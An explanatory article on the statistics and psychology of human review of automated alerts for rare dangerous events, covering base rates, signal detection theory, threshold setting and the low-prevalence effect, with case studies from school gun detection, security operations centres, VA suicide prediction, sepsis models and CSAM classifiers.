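# Human review of automated alerts on rare, dangerous events

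## The path from alert to decision, and the arithmetic of rare events

In human review of automated alerts, software (the detector) checks a large stream of cases and flags the few that may be rare and dangerous events. People then decide which of these flags, or alerts, to act on. Schools use such systems to look for guns on camera, hospitals to catch patients who are getting worse, companies to find intruders in their computer networks, and AI companies to find users who may be planning suicide or an attack. Because nearly all the cases are harmless, most alerts can be false even when the detector is very good, and reviewers then spend most of their time dismissing false alerts. Research on the subject comes from probability theory, signal detection theory (the study of how people and instruments tell signals from noise) and the records of organisations that run such systems.

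### One alert and its stages

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was eating a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. The county's schools use Omnilert, which searches images from more than 7,000 cameras for objects that look like firearms. It raised an alert at 7:04 p.m. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), two school safety officials and a police department liaison reviewed the alert and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the same alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Allen told Griffin (2025), a reporter, that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, and they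 found the empty bag.

This kind of alert begins as a score, here a measure of how closely an object in the picture resembles a gun. A harmless object can score high, while a half-hidden gun can score low. The Baltimore Banner reported that a company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other faults in the image. Allen disagreed when the police showed him the picture. The system raises an alert when the score exceeds a set threshold, and a badly chosen threshold either swamps reviewers with alerts or keeps real events from reaching them. The school system's timeline included neither the score nor the threshold.

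Alerts then wait in a queue, where a real one can become outdated while reviewers work through harmless ones. The wait at Kenwood was about a minute. Security teams with longer queues often divide the work. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a first tier of analysts who sort incoming alerts, a second who investigate and escalate, and a third who hunt for threats and do forensic work.

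Next a reviewer examines the case, and may misread it or lack the context to judge it. Even if the reviewer correctly confirms or dismisses the alert, other people may not act accordingly. This is roughly what happened at Kenwood, where an inspector general found that five people in the school system and ten in the police department had received the notification. The alert was correctly cancelled within two minutes, but this did not prevent the principal's call.

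The action taken after an alert can go too far or not far enough. In Baltimore County, armed police responded to a cancelled alert. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the opposite error. Its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), told the Canadian government that an automated system had detected the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack, and that the case had gone to human review. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

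The last step is recording the outcome. If the record is wrong or missing, as it can be, nobody learns from the case. The Kenwood alert's final status in Omnilert was a cancellation, made 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. The problem is worse for dismissed alerts, because often nobody finds out whether the dismissal was right.

### Rates, and what they are rates of

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that are real events. The baseline is the normal readings or behaviour that people and software judge an alert against, such as what students usually carry at seven in the evening. Either can change without the other. During hockey season, for example, more students would carry long dark sticks past the cameras, which would change the baseline without adding any guns.

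The hit rate, which engineers also call recall and doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real events that the detector flags or a reviewer confirms. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags or the reviewer confirms. Precision, which medicine calls positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are real events. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% flags 1% of harmless cases, which does not mean that 1% of its alerts are false. The first percentage is out of all harmless cases and the second is out of all alerts, and these totals are very different when events are rare.

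Bayes' rule connects them. With base rate b, hit rate H and false-alarm rate F:

precision = (b × H) / (b × H + (1 − b) × F)

The top line counts real events that set off an alert, and the bottom line counts everything that sets one off.

Suppose a detector with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate screens 1,000,000 cases, of which 100 are real events. It flags 99 of the real events and 9,999 (1%) of the 999,900 harmless cases. A reviewer checks all 10,098 alerts and confirms 90% of the real ones and 5% of the harmless ones.

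| | Real events | Harmless cases | Total | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Alerts raised | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 | about 1% |
| Alerts confirmed | about 89 | about 500 | about 589 | about 15% |

About 11 real events are lost, one at the detector and ten at the reviewer. Some 500 harmless cases go forward as confirmed dangers.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. Before any alert, the odds that a case is real are 1 to 9,999. An alert multiplies them by H/F, which is 99, and brings them to 1 to 101. The reviewer's confirmation multiplies them by 0.90/0.05, which is 18, and brings them to 18 to 101, or the 15% in the table. To bring a confirmed alert to even odds, the reviewer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9% while keeping the hit rate at 90%. If the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, a second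 reviewer with the same rates, working on the confirmed cases, would raise precision to 76% but miss about nine more real events. Their mistakes would probably be related, because both would be looking at the same ambiguous evidence.

Only one of the 989,902 unflagged cases is real. But real events are so rare that a detector that never raised an alert would still be right in 99.99% of cases, so overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure here.

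The example makes two generous assumptions. The first is that someone reviews every alert, which would take 168 hours at one minute each. If reviewers got through only a random half of the queue, they would confirm about 45 real events and miss 55. The second is that the reviewer's rates stay fixed, although reviewers can miss more when real events are rare. The 5% also has to be measured on flagged cases. The 9,999 false alarms are the harmless cases that most resemble danger, so a reviewer who scored 5% on ordinary harmless cases would very likely do worse on these.

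### Discriminability and the criterion

A hit rate means little alone because a reviewer can reach 100% by confirming every alert. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell real events from harmless cases from their readiness to say "real". In its standard model, each case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of danger. The evidence from harmless cases follows a bell curve, and the evidence from real events follows another of the same width but with a higher mean. The reviewer confirms any case whose evidence is above a personal cut-off. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the means of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those means.

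d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64. A positive c is conservative, meaning the reviewer demands more evidence before confirming, and a negative c is liberal.

The reviewer in the example has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.93, and a c of 0.18, which is slightly conservative. The detector's d′ is 4.65 and its c is 0. If the same reviewer becomes stricter, with no change in d′, until the false-alarm rate on alerts is 1%, the criterion rises to 0.86 and the hit rate drops to about 73%. The reviewer then confirms about 172 alerts, of which 42% are real, and the two stages together miss 28 real events, up from 11. Moving the criterion reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires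 a higher d′, which takes better evidence or a reviewer who is better at interpreting it.

The formulas depend on the two curves having the same bell shape. If they do not, d′ changes somewhat with the criterion, so comparisons between reviewers with very different criteria are less reliable.

### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson (1999) set out this problem for the computer security field in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which he extended in a journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result by the quality of the test alone, ignoring how common the condition is. Axelsson began with a medical test whose figures match the million cases above. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 is ill, so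 someone who tests positive again has only a 1% chance of being ill.

Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. With a perfect hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of alarms are real. Lowering the hit rate to 70% only reduces that share to 58%. Raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with a perfect hit rate. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms, and that in his scenario it would need a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000. When he compared published tests with that standard, several systems had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. Detectors that flag unusual behaviour did worst, while some that match known attack patterns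 came close to the standard.

Axelsson's arithmetic is sound, but he acknowledged that his inputs were guesses. He had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he drew on studies of power stations and other plants to argue that operators would lose faith in a device long before half its alarms were false. His article uses "false alarm rate" sometimes for the share of harmless events that set off an alarm and sometimes for the share of alarms that are false, which shows how easily the two are confused.

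He also asked what counts as one case, since the base rate depends on the answer, but he left the question open. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. At those base rates, the example's detector would have a precision of about 13% for users and 5% for messages. The two estimates differ in definition as well as unit, and OpenAI warned that they could change materially as its methods improve. The base rate of such rare events is itself hard to measure, because counting them requires a detector that produces false alarms of its own.

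### A measured case

For a long time, there was little public data to compare with Axelsson's assumptions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) supplied some in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, drawing on the security operations centre (the team that watches an organisation's networks) at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They analysed 115.6 million alerts from one network monitoring tool between 2018 and 2022 and matched them with the centre's forensic reports on successful attacks.

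Later papers, such as *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026), tend to repeat two of the study's figures together, 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day and 0.01% tied to real attacks, but the two cover different spans. The daily counts are averages for two periods, about 134,700 up to August 2020 and about 25,000 from December 2020, after the centre had begun to block some traffic automatically. The 0.01% covers only the second period, when 1,114 of 14,429,534 alerts, or about one in 13,000, came from successful attacks. A single attack produced 1,101 of those. Without it the count would be 13 alerts in 14.4 million, so the percentage depends heavily on how many alerts one attack happened to trigger.

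That intruder got into a misconfigured database server at 3:42 a.m. on 10 November 2021. The first alert about the break-in came two minutes later, when the server began scanning other machines, and an analyst cut it off at 7:11. There were 17,839 alerts that day. In the month before, scans of the centre's machines from the attacker's address had set off five alerts, and none of them had stood out.

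Precision in this centre also depends heavily on which alerts count as real events. Yang and colleagues attributed 27% of the second period's alerts to failed attack attempts and 49% to "benign triggers", where the rule matched correctly but the behaviour had a legitimate reason, such as a security vendor's test. They could not explain the remaining 24%, which might include attacks that the team missed. Counting failed attempts as real events raises precision from 0.01% to at least 27%. Practitioners interviewed for *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, made the same distinction and attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

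The data come from one research centre with an unusually open network, and the researchers do not expect the numbers to carry over to every security team. The data do confirm that the rarity Axelsson assumed can occur in practice. His formula leaves out attacks that set off no relevant network alert, which were four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Users or other parties discovered those four, which even a careful reviewer could not have found in the alert queue.

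Automatic blocking handled 45% of the second period's alerts but still left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. The other common remedy is to add an exception to a rule that fires too often, such as one for a backup program that behaves like an intruder. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced such exceptions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% were still in force after three years. Each exception removes false alarms but may also remove real detections. By choosing the right file name, an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% of the exceptions that depended on a file's path.

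## How a fixed alert threshold is set

An alert threshold is the score above which a detector raises an alert. In principle, the choice of threshold depends on how bad a missed event is compared with a needless review. In practice, many organisations start from the number of alerts their staff can handle, or keep a statistical convention or the software's default setting.

### By cost

Suppose the detector gives each case a probability p of being a real event. Let C_miss be the cost of leaving a real event unflagged and C_FA the cost of a needless review. Flagging wastes C_FA if the case is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. Leaving the case alone has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

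p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA

and collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless review, the threshold is a probability of 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Any case more likely than that to be dangerous should go to a reviewer, even though about 999 in every 1,000 cases right at the threshold are harmless.

The rule can also be written in terms of the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the case were real than if it were harmless. With base rate b, Bayes' rule turns the condition above into

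likelihood ratio > (C_FA / C_miss) × (1 − b) / b

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and the same costs, the evidence has to be about ten times more likely under a real event than under a harmless one. At 1 in 100,000, it has to be about 100 times more likely. Above a base rate of roughly 0.1%, the required ratio drops below 1, so reviewers should see even some cases where the evidence leans towards a harmless explanation. Two schools with the same cameras and the same view of the costs could therefore need quite different thresholds if their base rates differ.

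The detector in the earlier example caught 99 of 100 real events among a million cases and raised 9,999 false alarms. If its scores follow the two bell curves of signal detection theory, the cost rule would set a stricter threshold, at which the detector would catch about 97 real events and raise about 2,400 false alarms. It would miss two or three more events, but catching each of those would take more than 3,000 extra reviews, and the stated costs justify only 1,000 per event.

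The precision of the alerts would be about 4%, some 40 times the threshold probability, because most flagged cases score well above the cut-off. This figure is an average over all alerts, but the cost rule concerns the lowest-scoring one, so a manager who knows only the precision can't tell whether the threshold is too low.

The inputs to this simple formula are complicated. A needless review may take a minute of someone's time, but some end with police at the door. The earlier reviewer confirms 90% of real events and 5% of harmless cases. If a wrong confirmation does as much harm as 50 reviews, then on average a false alarm does as much harm as 3.5 reviews, and an alert on a real event prevents harm equal to 900 reviews instead of 1,000. The threshold rises to about 0.39%, nearly four times its earlier value.

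A detector's score also may not be a probability. A score of 80 out of 100 need not mean an 80% chance that the case is real, so someone has to check the scores against outcomes before putting them into the formula. That is hard near 0.1%, where only one case in a thousand should turn out real.

People disagree about how bad a missed death or attack is. They can still use the formula in reverse, since any threshold t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a needless review. A team that reviews nothing below a 5% probability is treating a miss as only 19 times as bad.

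The harm from an error also depends on what happens after the flag. In 2025, Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web before training its AI models on them, and removed those suspected of being child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It filed 1,098,047 reports about the removed files to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. Human reviewers later verified 4,376, and Amazon withdrew the other 99.6%. A very low threshold makes sense for cleaning a training set, because wrongly removing a picture does almost no harm. A false report does far more harm, some of it to NCMEC. If a missed case is judged 1,000 times as bad as a false report, an average precision of 0.4% could still justify reporting, but that ratio would have to account for the work of everyone who handles the report.

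### By capacity

A team that can review 1,000 cases cannot use a threshold that produces 2,500 alerts. It can instead rank the cases by score and flag the top 1,000, which sets the threshold at the thousandth-highest score. The table applies this to the same million cases. Total cost counts each false alarm as 1 and each missed event as 1,000.

| Rule | Alerts | Real events flagged | Precision | Total cost |
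|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 10,098 | 99 | 1% | about 11,000 |
| Cost rule at 1,000 to 1 | about 2,490 | about 97 | 4% | about 5,700 |
| Top 0.1% of cases | 1,000 | about 94 | 9% | about 7,200 |

Limited review capacity causes this team to miss about three real events. Hiring people to review another 1,490 alerts would find them at about 500 reviews per event, which is worthwhile at the stated costs. Limited capacity causes so few misses only because the detector is so good.

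Since 2017, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has applied a capacity rule to a much harder problem, identifying patients at risk of suicide. Its programme, REACH VET, estimates this risk from health records. According to *The Veterans Health Administration REACH VET Program*, the original model used 61 variables and ran every month at each of 140 facilities, on patients who had received care in the previous 24 months. It listed the top 0.1% of patients for extra attention, about 6,500 people a month nationally, or 46 per facility. Clinicians review these patients' care and contact them. Because each facility takes its own top 0.1%, a patient could be listed at one facility but not at another with the same score.

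The model's developers found a suicide rate in this top tier 39 times that of VA patients in general, and expected more than 89 of the 6,500 people to die by suicide within 12 months, so the precision is about 1.4%. The hit rate is about 3.9%, because the group makes up 0.1% of patients and has 39 times the average rate. About 96% of the VA patients who die by suicide over the following year are therefore not on a given month's list. In the bell-curve model, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 1.3, compared with 4.65 for the detector in the table.

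The model cannot flag people who are not patients. The figures above imply roughly 2,300 suicides a year among the patients it scores, while GovExec's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) gives an estimate of 6,407 among all veterans in 2022.

*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health-Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) examines whether the programme helps the patients it flags. The study had no randomised control group, so the researchers compared changes in outcomes over time. For patients who entered the programme between March 2017 and December 2018, they measured the change from the six months before entry to the six months after. They then subtracted the same change among patients whom the model would have flagged in 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, and adjusted for trends among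 patients whose scores fell just short of the cut-off.

Patients in the programme kept more outpatient appointments and were more likely to have a new safety plan, a written plan for getting through a suicidal crisis. They also had fewer mental health admissions, emergency visits and recorded suicide attempts. McCarthy and colleagues did not find an effect on deaths by suicide, though they had cause-of-death data for only part of the group. A modest effect would also be hard to detect, because a count of 89 deaths can vary by chance by about nine in either direction, which is as many deaths as the programme would prevent if it reduced them by 10%.

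The right threshold depends on how well outreach works, which is not yet known. If a missed death is 1,000 times as bad as a needless outreach, and outreach always worked, the VA should contact everyone with a yearly risk above 0.1%. That is only about three times the average patient's risk, so the list would be enormous. If outreach prevented one death in 20, the threshold would be about 2%, and the average patient on the present list would fall below it. The present list, the top 0.1% of patients by risk, may therefore be far too short or too long. For now, its length is set by how many patients the VA has the capacity to contact.

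It also hides changes in risk. If every patient's risk doubled next month, the list would still have 6,500 names on it.

The VA has kept the programme and revised the model. *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes REACH VET 2.0, a model with 650 predictors built on the records of more than 7 million veterans between 2016 and 2019. A better ranking could put more of the people at greatest risk into the same 6,500 places. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that a funding law for fiscal 2026 encourages the VA to use predictive modelling for suicide prevention, and that the programme has been criticised for its treatment of women.

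### By statistical limit or vendor default

Many monitoring systems raise an alert when a reading is more than a set distance from its usual value, often three standard deviations. This rule is appealing because nobody has to estimate how much harm an error would do or how often dangerous events happen. If readings follow a bell curve, about 0.27% of normal ones fall outside that limit. This is tolerable for one machine that someone reads once a day. With 5 million readings a day, it produces about 13,500 false alarms even if nothing is wrong, and real data usually have more extreme values than a bell curve does. An alert also shows only that a reading is unusual, and most unusual readings are not dangerous.

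A vendor's default has a different weakness because the vendor chose it without seeing the buyer's cases. A well-known example is the sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, which scored patients on their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, about 7%.

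"External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients" tested Epic's model at a threshold of 6, within the range that Epic recommended. The model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, a precision of 12%. It caught 33% of sepsis cases and missed 1,709 patients. It also flagged 17% of the stays without sepsis, which is a very high false-alarm rate. Sepsis is far more common among hospital patients than intrusions are in network traffic or suicide is among veterans, which helps explain why the precision is much higher than the figures for network alerts or REACH VET.

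The flagged patients included only 183 with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. Doctors were already treating most of the other flagged patients with sepsis, so alerts about them added little. The hospital would have looked at about 38 flagged patients for each one whose care the alert might have changed. Likewise, C_miss in the cost formula should include only the harm that an alert could still prevent.

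Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it, but tuning the threshold could not have fixed these results. A hit rate of 33% with a false-alarm rate of 17% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5. At that d′, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of sepsis cases would also flag about 63% of the other patients.

These figures no longer apply to Epic's current product. The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it. Local training can improve the scores themselves, so it addresses the weakness found in the Michigan study more directly than a new default threshold would. Each hospital still has to find out how well its own version works.

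Michigan could at least run the test, but buyers of child-safety software often have much less to go on. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, complained that vendors publish little standardised information about how their detectors perform or where they fail. In their experience, organisations routinely abandon such tools because they cannot evaluate them.

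### What a better detector buys

A better detector can cut false alarms without missing more real events. Suppose an improved version of the detector in the table keeps the 99% hit rate but lowers the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises d′ only from 4.65 to 4.90. The number of alerts falls from 10,098 to about 5,100, and precision nearly doubles, to 1.9%. If the organisation instead kept the old false-alarm rate and used the improvement to catch more events, the hit rate would rise only to 99.5%, because the original detector already missed so few.

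OpenAI reported a gain of this kind in November 2026, when it released a classifier that scores images for possible CSAM and is free to vetted organisations. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated on user-uploaded images that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags would raise precision by a factor of 1/0.52, or 1.92. OpenAI also stated that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which is the same result expressed as precision.

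The amount of needless work saved depends on the old tool's precision. If 100 of every 1,000 old flags were abusive, false alarms would fall from 900 to 420, or by 53%. If 400 were abusive, they would fall from 600 to 120, or by 80%. With fewer flags, the staff who review the images would also see less traumatic material. The comparison gives little information about the hit rate, because two tools can find the same number of abusive images while both miss many others.

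OpenAI (2026) separates offline and online evaluations in the classifier's model card, a document that describes how a model was built and how well it works. The card has a separate section on what precision means in the online evaluation. Keeping the two evaluations apart matters because abusive images can be far more common in a test set than among real uploads. Suppose a classifier flags 85% of abusive images and 0.1% of harmless ones. Its precision would be 99.9% on a test set where half the images are abusive, but about 8% on uploads where one image in 10,000 is abusive. OpenAI also explains how it chose the version it launched. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) praise the card for its substantial detail on the trade-off between precision and hit rate, and say such openness is rare in this field.

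Early users of the classifier reported figures that are easy to misread side by side because they measure different things. At fal, a company that hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, which is the precision for the highest scores only. SafetyKit, which makes moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is a hit rate. The video company invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier.

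The card also shows that a single threshold can protect some groups less than others. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. They warn that, if the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children could more often go undetected. They also credit OpenAI for publishing the gap, since other developers do not publish comparable figures and may do no better.

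Lowering the threshold for everyone would find more of the missed images but also cause more false alarms. On the bell-curve model, raising a hit rate from 61.3% to 84.5% means lowering the threshold by about 0.73 standard deviations. If the false-alarm rate started at 0.1%, it would rise to about 0.9%, or nine times as many false alarms. Better training data could narrow the gap in hit rates without adding false alarms, if a shortage of suitable examples is what causes it.

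### Ranking instead of a threshold

A classifier's scores can be used to rank items for review without triggering alerts. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* says the OpenAI tool's scores help reviewers decide which images to examine first. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, lists a Google service that likewise assigns images and videos a review priority.

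Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System*, make the fullest case for dropping the yes/no threshold. They work with Delphi, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that monitors up to 5 million health data points a day for signs of outbreaks and for reporting errors. The group first tried statistical limits that adjusted to recent data, and got tens of thousands of alerts a day. Grouping the alerts hid important ones, because nobody knew in advance whether to group them by place, disease measure or something else. The reviewers abandoned the alerts and returned to inspecting the data by hand, using intuition or the news to decide where to look. They missed important events, especially in smaller regions.

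Joshi and colleagues trace this failure to the threshold. An alert that barely passes the threshold looks the same as an extreme one, so a reviewer with thousands of alerts and little time does not know where to start. A reviewer who finds nothing interesting cannot tell whether the day was calm or the threshold was badly set. And since health data keep changing, staff have to keep adjusting the thresholds for millions of data streams. They tend to adjust them until the alerts match what reviewers expect, which makes the system good at finding familiar problems but poor at finding new ones.

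Their replacement scores each data point by how far it departs from what the reviewers define as expected, and lists the highest scores first. Reviewers start at the top and decide when to stop. The group had used manual inspection for 120 weeks and then a basic version of the ranking for 30 weeks. It then registered its evaluation plan and tested the full system for three months. During the test it added filters, then maps and summaries of where high scores were concentrated, and then a display of how scores had changed as data came in. Each phase lasted three to four weeks.

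Reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as they had with manual inspection. They logged up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two before. They also spotted broader patterns, such as repeated jumps in respiratory illness across several counties in Puerto Rico. They had recorded no such patterns during manual inspection and only two with the ranking alone.

The 54-fold gain is over the manual inspection that reviewers fell back on after the alerts had failed, although the abstract describes it as a gain over "traditional alert-based methods". The result does not show that ranking beats a well-tuned alert system by anything close to 54-fold. The gain over the bare ranking, given as five-fold in one place in the paper and six-fold in another, reflects the interface more than the ranking.

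The study had only three reviewers, and reviewers helped design the system they were testing. The phases ran in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Most importantly, Joshi and colleagues counted the events that reviewers recorded and had no independent list of the events that occurred, so the hit rate of either method is unknown. The study is good evidence that people will use a ranked list after abandoning a system that sent too many alerts, but weaker evidence that they miss fewer events with it.

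Ranking also gives up an organisation's commitment to look at every case above a threshold. The reviewer decides where to stop, and that point can change with their mood, workload or trust in the system. Joshi and colleagues call the number of rows a reviewer will read "unknown and unknowable", because nobody at Delphi has to read any set number. If a real event is at position 60 and the reviewer stops at 50, it is hard to say afterwards what went wrong, because the system listed the event and the reviewer never dismissed it.

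A list also works poorly for urgent events. Delphi's reviewers can work through yesterday's data, and the VA can draw up its list once a month, but a possible gun outside a school requires a decision within seconds on whether to interrupt someone. When there is more time, an organisation can rank its cases and also set a level above which staff must act, as some child welfare agencies do.

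## Why reviewers miss rare events

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of real events when they are rare. The example of a million cases assumed that a reviewer confirms 90% of flagged real events, however few the queue contains. Two decades of experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target in a cluttered picture, suggest that 90% is too high when real events are rare.

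When people search 40 bags, 20 of which contain weapons, they miss about four of the weapons, according to Jeremy Wolfe, who directs the Visual Attention Lab at Brigham and Women's Hospital. When the same 20 bags are among 1,000, people miss eight or nine (WBUR, *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They’re Rare*, 2011).

### The founding experiments

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The false alarm rate was only 0.03%.

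Psychologists already knew that people watching for brief, infrequent signals miss many of them because the signals disappear while their attention wanders. This does not explain the volunteers' misses well, because each picture stayed up until the volunteer chose to move on.

Wolfe and colleagues also mixed common and rare kinds of tool in the same run. People missed 11% of the most common kind, and the miss rate rose to 25% and then 52% for rarer kinds, even though people found plenty of tools overall.

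Other researchers have since found the low prevalence effect in many tasks. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists searches for driving hazards, weapons in baggage, cancers in mammograms, and skin lesions.

### How much evidence, and how long to look

A person searching a picture for a target looks at one item after another. They weigh the evidence that each item is the target and report a find if the evidence passes their criterion. Otherwise they move on. If they keep finding nothing, they eventually reach their quitting threshold, the point at which they give up and report that the picture contains no target.

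Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, argued that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they call an item a target and give up searching sooner.

Wolfe and Van Wert tested a simpler explanation, that people get used to answering "absent", answer it faster and faster, and make careless mistakes. They put targets in 98% of simulated bags, which should have made people rush their "present" answers instead. People made more false alarms, as a more liberal criterion predicts, but they did not answer "present" any faster. When the researchers then varied prevalence, the criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" changed with it, but d′ and the time to answer "present" did not. A change in the criterion alone would not explain why people's search times changed.

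*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) describes the criterion shift in terms of how evidence builds up over time. As it does, a person's judgement of an item drifts towards "target" or "distractor" until it reaches one of them. When targets are rare, the judgement starts closer to "distractor", so the person needs stronger evidence to call an item a target.

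A person who quits early may never look at the target, while a person with a strict criterion may look at it and dismiss it. Eye tracking can distinguish these two kinds of miss. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes a long-standing classification of radiologists' misses into targets they never looked at, targets they looked at for less than about half a second, and targets they examined at length but did not report. Researchers have traditionally thought the three types were about equally common, although that estimate covers misses of all causes and comes mostly from two-dimensional images.

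Careless key presses cause some misses. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, name them as a possible cause alongside early quitting and the stricter criterion. Letting people correct their last answer largely fixes these slips in easy tasks, but in harder tasks people still miss rare targets.

The role of early quitting is less settled than that of the criterion. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) rejects early quitting as the explanation for misses in dynamic search, where the display changes as people watch.

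### What a stricter criterion costs

Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0 checks 1,000 bags, 20 of which contain weapons. The reviewer misses 16% of the weapons and wrongly stops 16% of the harmless bags. If the criterion rises to 0.9 and d′ stays the same, misses rise to about 46% and false alarms fall to about 3%.

| Criterion | Weapons missed, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Share of stopped bags with a weapon |
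|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3 | about 156 | 10% |
| 0.9 | about 9 | about 28 | 28% |

The stricter reviewer makes 37 mistakes instead of 159 and looks better on most measures a manager could easily collect, but lets six more weapons onto the plane. The reviewer avoids about 21 false alarms for each additional weapon missed, so the stricter criterion is better only if a missed weapon is less than about 21 times as bad as a needless search.

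At this base rate, a reviewer who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would shift much further, to a criterion of about 1.9, and would miss about 83% of the weapons. The shift is therefore a sensible response to rarity when both kinds of mistake matter equally. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) illustrate this in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* by noting that someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer should probably doubt it. The shift causes harm in screening because a miss there is much worse than a false alarm.

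### The 2026 meta-analysis

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a low-prevalence condition, where 1% to 30% of trials had targets, and a medium-prevalence condition, where 40% to 60% did. The study measured the change in criterion and in d′ using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

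For the criterion, g was −1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. The researchers subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium one, so the negative sign means that people were more conservative when targets were rare. The effect is very large, but g is measured in standard deviations, so c itself did not necessarily move by 1.80. If people's criteria had a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, a g of that size would correspond to a shift of 0.9, as in the table.

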